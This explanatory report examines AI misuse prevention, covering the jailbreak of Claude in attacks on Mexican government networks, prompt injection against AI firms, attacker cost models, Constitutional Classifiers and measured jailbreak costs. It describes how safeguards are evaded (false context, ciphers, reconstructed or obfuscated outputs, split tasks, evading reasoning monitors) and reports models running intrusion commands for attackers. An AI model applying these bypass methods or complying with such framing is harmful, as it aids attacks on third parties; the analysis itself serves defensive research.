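# Attacker costs, user vigilance and smaller developers in the prevention of AI misuse

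## Deployed AI safeguards and the people who attack them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm, for instance to break into computer networks, run frauds, spread covert propaganda or get help with weapons. Companies that offer AI products try to prevent it with safeguards, which are all the measures a developer puts on a deployed system to stop harmful use, from training the model to refuse certain requests to closing the accounts of people who make them. Some users look for a jailbreak, a technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Whether prevention works depends on the safeguards, what an attacker must spend to get past them, what the attacker stands to gain, and whether the developer has the money and staff to keep up.

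### The Mexican government case

In December 2025 an unknown person or small group began using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to break into the networks of Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity startup, made the campaign public in February 2026. It counted 150 gigabytes of stolen data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records and government employees' login details.

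Claude did not cooperate at first and warned of malicious intent. When the attacker, posing as a security tester working with permission, told it to delete logs, Claude objected that legitimate testers don't need to hide their actions. The attacker then changed approach, and Claude complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests. When Claude ran into problems, the attacker turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned accounts.

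Accounts of the case differ on how hard the safeguards were to beat. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* reports that the group needed more than 1,000 prompts (written requests to the model) to get past them. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, which draws on the technical report that Gambit published in April 2026, reports that the attackers got past Claude's safeguards in about 40 minutes. It attributes the 1,000 prompts to the whole operation, in which they led to more than 5,000 commands. The Live Science account is probably more accurate, since it rests on the fuller report. If it is right, the safeguards delayed the attackers by less than an hour, plus whatever time they lost to later refusals, in a campaign of two and a half months.

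The misuse of Claude is close to settled, but the size of the theft still rests largely on Gambit's claims. The Mexican tax authority and the national electoral institute both denied any breach. The institute added that the story came solely from a private firm and had no public technical evidence behind it, and no Mexican authority had endorsed Gambit's findings by late February 2026, according to N+'s *¿Hubo Hackeo Masivo al SAT e INE con Chatbot de Inteligencia Artificial?* (2026). Gambit also had a commercial interest in the story, as it released the research alongside news of $61 million in funding. However, Anthropic confirmed the jailbreak, and Gambit asked the industrial security company Dragos for help with the attack on Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analysed over 350 files from that attack and found a significant compromise of the utility's office network.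 This does not conflict with the utility's statement that it detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, because Dragos dates the break-in to January 2026.

### Models, products and where the safeguards sit

The distinction between a model and a product matters for preventing misuse, and saying "Claude refused" blurs it. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A product is what people use, and it wraps one or more models in other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

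Some safeguards sit inside the model and others in the product around it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Probes monitor the model's internal computations for signs of misuse; Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had them. Sandboxing limits the files, networks and tools that a model can reach when it acts on a computer. Human approval means that a person must agree to a risky step before the model takes it. Account monitoring looks for abuse in a customer's activity over time and can lead to a ban. Developers also pay red teams to attack their systems and find weaknesses before real attackers do.

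Each of these has information about only part of what an attacker is doing. OpenAI said that its models refused the attempts it had identified as breaches of its policies. Yet Gambit found that the attackers had passed stolen material through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and got back 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. Both statements can be true, because a request to summarise a server's contents looks mostly harmless if a safeguard cannot tell where the contents came from.

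Every safeguard outside the model depends on the developer running the system. A hosted model stays on the company's own computers, and customers reach it through an app or through an API, which lets their software send requests directly. The provider can log or block any request, close the account behind it, or change the safeguards for everybody at once. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between fully closed and fully open, and some hosted services let customers retrain a model for their own purposes, but the most important distinction for preventing misuse is whether users can download the model. A malicious user who has downloaded it can, unmonitored, retrain it until it stops refusing or delete the code that filters its answers. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install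 a fix.

There are still good reasons to release weights. Researchers can examine the model, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and groups that cannot afford to train a model from scratch can adapt one to a minority language. The safety risk depends on how capable the model is, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

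### Misuse and prompt injection

The attackers in Mexico had Claude accounts and typed the requests, and their victims were third parties. In prompt injection, an outsider turns an AI tool against its user by hiding instructions in material the tool will read, such as a web page or an email.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who got malicious instructions into the automated testing environment of a firm that sells AI services. The criminal obtained the credentials stored there, including API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to a model provider, and used the stolen keys to continue attacking that firm and others. A follow-on campaign hit about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The campaign's stated aim was to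 gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but it never did.

Misuse and prompt injection call for different defences. A ban can stop a misuser, at least until they find another account, but it does nothing about an outsider who never had an account with the tool. Refusal training also helps less against prompt injection, because the injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending a file, that is harmful only because the user never wanted it. Prompt injection also makes the user's vigilance matter, meaning how often the user checks what an AI tool says or does and catches what is wrong. In plain misuse the user is the attacker, so this check is missing. As the Russian-speaking criminal's case shows, one attack can also enable the other, since stolen keys allow further misuse at the victim's expense and under the victim's name.

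### Novices, criminals and experts

Novices have the most to gain from AI because they have little skill. Researchers at Amazon found in early 2026 that low-skilled attackers had broken into more than 600 firewall devices with commercially available AI tools. In the Monterrey intrusion, Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial control systems, but Claude identified, without being prompted to, a server that linked the office network to the systems that run the plant. Claude then carried out an automated password-guessing attack on the server. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed what appears to be a related campaign in Mexico and Ecuador, with servers still active in June 2026. Those attackers relied on commercial models to get past technical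 hurdles, and they left their own server open for researchers to read.

Criminals seeking profit may have more skill, but they stand out because they treat an attack as a business. Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Such attackers have no attachment to a particular target, so if one becomes expensive to attack, they can move to another.

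Experts and state groups could do serious harm before AI, and mostly gain speed and scale from it. One operator in Anthropic's report, which the company links to the Russian espionage group known publicly as Midnight Blizzard, set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. State groups want specific secrets from specific people, so they will keep spending on a hard target long after a criminal would have given up.

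These types of attacker overlap. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist with neither a profit motive nor state backing ran a campaign against European political parties and related organisations, entirely on stolen API keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic concludes from such cases that sophistication no longer reveals who is behind an attack, and that intent is now the main difference between criminals and states. This may be true of the cases it chose, but they were the most notable ones from its own platform, so they are weak evidence of how common each type of attacker is.

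### When a project is worth starting

An attacker's whole plan to cause harm, here called a project, takes many attempts, each of them one try at getting a harmful answer or action out of a model. A project is worth starting, from the attacker's point of view, when

p × V > S + A + T + R

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds and V is what success is worth to the attacker. On the other side, S is the cost of searching for a jailbreak, A is the cost of access to a model and other tools, T is the cost of the attacker's time on everything else, and R is the risk of being caught, meaning the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss it would bring.

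Suppose a criminal values their time at $15 an hour and thinks a data theft has a 10% chance of bringing in $20,000, so p × V is $2,000. These numbers are invented.

| Cost | Without AI | With AI, weak safeguards | With AI, stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a jailbreak (S) | $0 | $150 (10 hours) | $900 (60 hours) |
| Access (A) | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Other time (T) | $3,000 (200 hours) | $600 (40 hours) | $600 (40 hours) |
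| Risk of being caught (R) | $200 | $400 | $400 |
| Total | $3,300 | $1,350 | $2,100 |

The theft loses money without AI but is profitable with AI and weak safeguards, even though the prize is the same. Anthropic reports the same pattern in its cases, where AI reduces the skill and labour a campaign needs but leaves the payoffs largely unchanged, so targets that were once too marginal become worth attacking. The stronger safeguards in the last column make the theft unprofitable again without being unbreakable, because they only have to add more than $650 to the attacker's costs. But an attacker can spread the cost of finding a jailbreak over several thefts. If the same jailbreak works for two, the search costs $450 per theft and the total cost of each falls to $1,650, which is low enough to make the theft profitable.

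The example leaves out uplift, the amount by which an AI system raises an attacker's chance of causing harm above what other tools already allow. Uplift would increase p and make the project even more attractive. The example also assumes that V is a sum of money, which isn't true for a spy or an activist, and that attackers work out their costs in advance. The attackers in the Mexican case may not have done so. Gambit's chief strategy officer thought some of the break-ins were opportunistic, because the attackers kept asking Claude where else they might find government identities.

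In the Mexican case, S was apparently only 40 minutes, and T was by far the largest cost. R is harder to judge. The attackers lost their accounts, but Dragos still described them as unknown after Gambit's April report.

### Three kinds of smaller developer

Defenders also have limited budgets. The largest laboratories can pay for red teams, classifiers and investigators, but most organisations that offer AI to the public cannot, at least not on that scale. These smaller developers come in three kinds.

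A small model maker trains its own model, so it controls every layer and could in principle install every safeguard, but it has to build or buy each one. Capability can cost much less to acquire than protection. Through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, according to Bengio and colleagues. Distillation does not copy the classifiers and account monitoring that surround the stronger model.

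A team that adapts an open-weight model inherits its flaws, including any weakness to known attacks. Attackers can download the same weights and practise on them in private, as often as they like, before they attack the team's product. If the original developer publishes a fix, the team has to notice and install it. No upstream provider monitors the requests, so the team has to do any monitoring itself.

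A firm that builds a product such as a customer service chatbot on another company's hosted model is better protected in one respect, because the model comes with the provider's refusal training and the provider can monitor the traffic. But the firm's product reads messages from strangers and may be connected to customer records, which makes prompt injection a direct threat. The firm also holds API keys that are worth stealing. In the thefts by ShinyHunters affiliates that Anthropic investigated, the keys came from the systems of Anthropic's customers, not Anthropic's own, and the attackers used one key for roughly three weeks. Such traffic looks to the provider like the firm's, so the firm may be billed for the attack and, if the provider closes the account, lose its product as well.

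## How safeguards on deployed products are bypassed

A request to a hosted model can pass through half a dozen safeguards before and after the user gets an answer. Attackers get past them by exploiting gaps in the information available to each one. They may disguise the meaning of a request, give false context, claim authority they don't have, spread the harm over several turns of a conversation, or split a task into parts that look harmless individually. Many products have only some of the safeguards described here, and developers arrange them differently.

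### One request, layer by layer

When someone asks a chatbot for a program to break into a hospital's patient database, the first safeguard is the provider's account check. The provider uses information about the customer, such as payment details or past violations, to decide whether to serve them and sometimes which version of a model to give them. The check does not use any information about the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. An account check fails against anyone who holds a legitimate customer's credentials, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did with their stolen keys. It also fails against attackers with no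 record of abuse, including everyone attacking for the first time.

An input classifier then scores the request before the model answers, and the provider blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. The classifier would probably catch the request for a break-in program if it were plainly worded, so the attacker disguises it with a cipher, a metaphor or text inside an image. This works when the main model can decode the disguise but the smaller classifier can't. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, advises developers to build filters that handle common encodings. It also advises scoring the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns that each look harmless.

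A classifier also covers only the subjects its developer trained it on. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block some topics outside their scope and doesn't consider others harmful.

Next, the model itself either helps or refuses, depending on its refusal training. It works from the full conversation, including any instructions from the firm that built the product and the results of any tools it has used. Its main weakness is that attackers can give it false context. The same break-in program can serve a crime or an authorised security test, and the model usually cannot check which. The attacker in the Mexican case posed as an authorised tester. In August 2026 hackers got the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies by telling it that a break-in was only a simulation, according to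 Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority over a user's claims. Timm and colleagues add that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, which leave more room to recognise a manipulative framing. Neither measure can establish whether a user really has permission.

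Persistent users can also get past a model's refusals. In June 2026 an AI researcher published what looked like a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and that this did not disable the separate classifiers. That is a fair defence for products with classifiers, but where a product relies on refusal training alone, a user who gets past the refusals has overcome the main obstacle to a harmful answer.

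The provider can also monitor the model while it works on the request. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can flag a plan to write the break-in program even if the final answer will be in cipher. Developers have to train a model to follow the user's stylistic instructions in its answers but not in its reasoning, and Timm and colleagues think this could make reasoning easier to monitor. Disguised wording is less effective against probes on the model's internal computations, because the model has to decode the request to answer it. False context probably still works, because a model that treats the break-in as an authorised test will describe it that way in its reasoning.

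An output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still writing it, so that the provider can cut it off partway. A disguised request that got past the earlier checks fails at this point if the answer is in plain instructions, so attackers ask for a disguised answer too. The hardest disguises to catch replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the answer makes sense only to someone who also has the request. Output classifiers are also weak against tasks split into harmless-looking parts. For example, scripts that read a database or copy files are everyday tools, and an attacker can request one of each in separate conversations and combine them later.

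Of these layers, only later review of the account's activity can connect the separate conversations, and banning the account at that point cannot take back answers the attacker already has. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists among five current practices against extreme misuse. A jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned, although a capable model may be able to work some of it out.

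### Why blocking known prompts is not enough

When a jailbreak becomes public, developers block that prompt. This works against the original wording, but the method behind the prompt can still work in new words. Timm and colleagues took most of their attack methods from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and rewrote them because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording in circulation.

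They sorted these mechanisms into 67 building blocks in four groups. The 23 core strategies contain the harmful request, for instance inside a fictional document. The 21 augmentations support the attack without containing the request, such as a persona for the model or an appeal to false authority. The 17 transformations change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. The 6 follow-ups are fixed messages the attacker sends after the model's first answer, such as a request for more detail.

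An attack in this scheme combines one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. Most of the variety comes from the augmentations, because an attacker can use any subset of the 21, which gives 2^21, or about 2.1 million, possibilities. Multiplying by 23 core strategies, 18 choices of transformation (17 or none) and 7 choices of follow-up (6 or none) gives about 6 billion combinations. Not all of them are valid, but Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million that are.

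In July 2026, 1,000 random combinations were tested for universal jailbreaks, defined as single reusable jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 qualified. If that sample is representative, a space of 100 million combinations contains roughly 6 million universal jailbreaks for that model, and a developer patching a thousand a day would need about 17 years to patch them all. Combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer did much better than random ones, with 385 of 500 qualifying on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts are more likely too low than too high, because the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successes that human labellers identified in a sample.

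None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Both models could still be vulnerable, because the test left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

### Constitutional Classifiers

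A classifier must recognise harmful content in many forms to stop attacks that use new wording. The need became urgent in 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues note. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are among the best-documented attempts to build such a classifier.

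In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers to detect harmful content, one for requests and one for answers. They started with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that list permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. They had a model without harmlessness training write questions on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreaks, had a model generate new attacks, and added a pool of ordinary harmless text. The output classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. To cover a new threat, a developer can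 edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

In automated tests on jailbreaks that were not in the classifiers' training data, the protected model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Human red-teamers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused far more harmless requests than this version. One red-teamer seemed to have succeeded, but the researchers traced the result to a programming error that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

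Further testing found two classes of attack that beat the classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the attacker has the model disguise its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded by replacing the input and output classifiers, which scored the request and the answer separately, with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the request.

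This improved security but cost 50% more than the old pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed on only about 10% of traffic for closer inspection. They later replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which reuses numbers the main model already computed. They estimated that, for one open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

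Probes are hard to train because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, and a harmful answer may start with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word could not trigger it. They also gave the highest-scoring passages the most weight in training so that the probe did not learn to flag harmless openings. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block.

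The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 red-team requests | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
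| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost, as the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The company also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop probably came from better training and thresholds, because the old pair of classifiers in the table, a newer build of the 2025 design, already refused only 0.073%.

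The security gain is plausible, but it rests on very small counts. Red-teamers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 requests to the old pair and one in 198,000 requests to the final system. At the old rate, 198,000 requests would have produced between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Expert red-teamers working outside the main test found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

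Attacks that bypassed the old pair of safeguards often made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack that used both reconstruction and obfuscation, and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

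### How much several layers add

Developers stack safeguards because each one misses something, and the benefit depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. Take three layers that each miss 10% of attacks (an invented figure). If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. But if one trick beats all three, the attacks that pass the first layer pass the others too, and the combined miss rate can be as high as 10%, no better than a single layer.

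Even a small overlap in the layers' weaknesses can let many more attacks through. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of attacks use a trick that beats all three layers. The layers fail independently on the other 98%, and each layer still misses 10% of all attacks. About 2.05% of attacks then get through, twenty times as many as under full independence. Nearly all of them use the shared trick, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would not stop them. Attackers who find such a trick can also use it every time, so a miss rate measured on a fixed set of test attacks can be far too low.

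Layers therefore help most when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also let through fewer attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and used less compute. This is good evidence that the probe adds new information. However, the probe and the classifiers learned from similar training data, so both may miss a kind of harm that the constitution doesn't cover.

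False context, such as an invented purpose for a request, can defeat refusal training and reasoning monitors at the same time, because both depend on how the model interprets the situation. A classifier that blocks certain content whatever the stated purpose is less vulnerable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun using safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, taking into account how well the controls work together.

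### False alarms and the safety margin

A lower blocking threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent people, who will make up nearly all of those affected because harmful requests are so rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 530 is harmful. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would still leave about 5,000 harmless requests blocked, more than 50 for every harmful one.

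With odds like these, a single block is poor grounds for a ban, and developers have a reason to make false alarms less disruptive to users. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the system passed requests flagged by its classifiers to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. An attacker whose request is flagged also gets the weaker model's answer, subject to that model's safeguards. Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

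Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers aim to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and all high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which can be lawful or criminal depending on who authorised it. Because of the safety margin, they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and some benign work, such as debugging.

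When classifiers have a wide safety margin, they also block requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them is less useful because it reaches only those requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these minor jailbreaks, and distinguishes them from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal ones. The distinction mattered in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

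Anthropic then found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no extra help. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

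The safety margin also affects users with harmless questions. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other work sooner. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked experts for feedback, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, because beneficial and harmful research can involve the same steps. For example, making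 a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. This is possible if the classifiers have become better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones, which was the aim of the biology update. If Anthropic mainly raised the blocking threshold, the safety margin is smaller, and a minor jailbreak is more likely to produce harmful output.

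## What it costs to find a bypass

In the inequality for whether a project is worth starting, S is the cost of searching for a jailbreak. Safeguards affect this cost more directly than any other, and researchers have measured it in hours of skilled work, dollars spent on model calls and computation used. Most measure it for universal jailbreaks, because a project needs many answers and a jailbreak that works only once is of little use. Results range from ten minutes of work to thousands of hours without success, partly because the safeguards and tests differ.

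### Hours of skilled work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body whose red team attacks AI companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. AISI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works across a range of malicious requests and produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

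The time needed to find a bypass has risen, at least for some harms. AISI attacked two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the team had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Other harms are much less protected. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said in the 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Companies concentrate their classifiers and extra training on a few dangerous subjects. AISI says that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend,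 because strict blocking inconveniences fewer customers.

AISI found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. A strong link would have meant that protection improved without much extra spending as models became more capable. AISI used data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies described the trend as positive but small, and credits the 40-fold gain in biology to company investment. GPQA is a crude measure of capability, but his explanation also fits the finding that a single model was 30 times harder to jailbreak on biology than on other subjects, which general capability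 can't explain.

Strong cyber safeguards can also fail within a working day. In 2026, AISI's red team developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that the model carries out over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, and probably describes the same test.

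The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of that model's pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and blocked them before release, but AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

These hours also depend on the attackers' tools, which keep improving. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The New York Times describes red-teamers using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused a request about a biological weapon, until it complied. A defence that took six hours to bypass in 2026 may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2025. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric".

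### What Anthropic's bounty bought

Anthropic got much larger numbers when it opened a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers to outside red-teamers. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications through HackerOne, a platform that pays people to find security flaws, and invited 405 of the applicants. They estimate that 183 actively took part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and ran into the classifiers at least three times. Everyone tried to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions its jailbreak got the model to answer in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

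None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. The best reports mostly relied on exploiting the grading. Some replaced the question with a harmless-sounding version, and others got the model to give very long answers that matched many items on the graders' checklist without being especially useful.

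Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They counted the blocks of time in which each person used the system and calibrated the total against participants' own reports, which may have overstated the hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low pay for skilled security work. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

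The 4,720 hours of red-teaming that found no universal jailbreak still give a rough lower bound on the effort needed to find one. By the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in n tries, one can be 95% confident that it happens fewer than about 3 times in n. If every hour had the same chance of success, a universal jailbreak would therefore take at least 4,720 ÷ 3, or roughly 1,600 hours on average. That assumption is doubtful, because some red-teamers are much better than others. The estimate is also hard to compare with AISI's seven hours, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, while AISI's specialists were attacking a leading commercial system.

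### How FAR.AI put a dollar price on a jailbreak

The hours needed to find a bypass depend heavily on who is looking, so Timm and colleagues automated the attacker to get a price they could compare across models. Between late June and mid-July 2026, they ran the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks against each model, 1,000 random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

The study used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. An attempt counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Human reviewers found that the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the reported jailbreaks were mostly real.

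Running every candidate on every request against four models would have taken 1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million attempts. To save money, Timm and colleagues filtered the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each candidate on 8 requests from the domain and kept it if at least 4 succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
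3. They ran the remaining candidates on all 72 requests. A candidate that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The first stage took 240,000 attempts, about a ninth of the full number, and would rarely reject a good candidate. If all requests are equally hard, a candidate that works on 75% of them has about a 3% chance of failing this stage. One that works on 25% has about an 11% chance of passing, but the later stages would almost certainly remove it.

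### Average spend and the cost of the first jailbreak

Timm and colleagues report an average spend, which is the money used on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Random search found 63 on Grok 4.5, at $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each, so the searches cost about $3,700 and $5,000 in total.

An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimated the cost to someone who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests, then runs the promising ones on a larger sample of 103 to confirm that they are reliable. The formula is

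cost = c × n × m × d

Here c is the average price of one attempt, based on the length of the text and the provider's prices, and n is how many attempts the attacker expects to make on each candidate. Every candidate gets 8 attempts, and the share s that pass the screen get another 95, for a total of 103, so n = 8 + 95s. The attacker tries m candidates before one passes both tests, and d corrects for near-duplicates among the successful ones.

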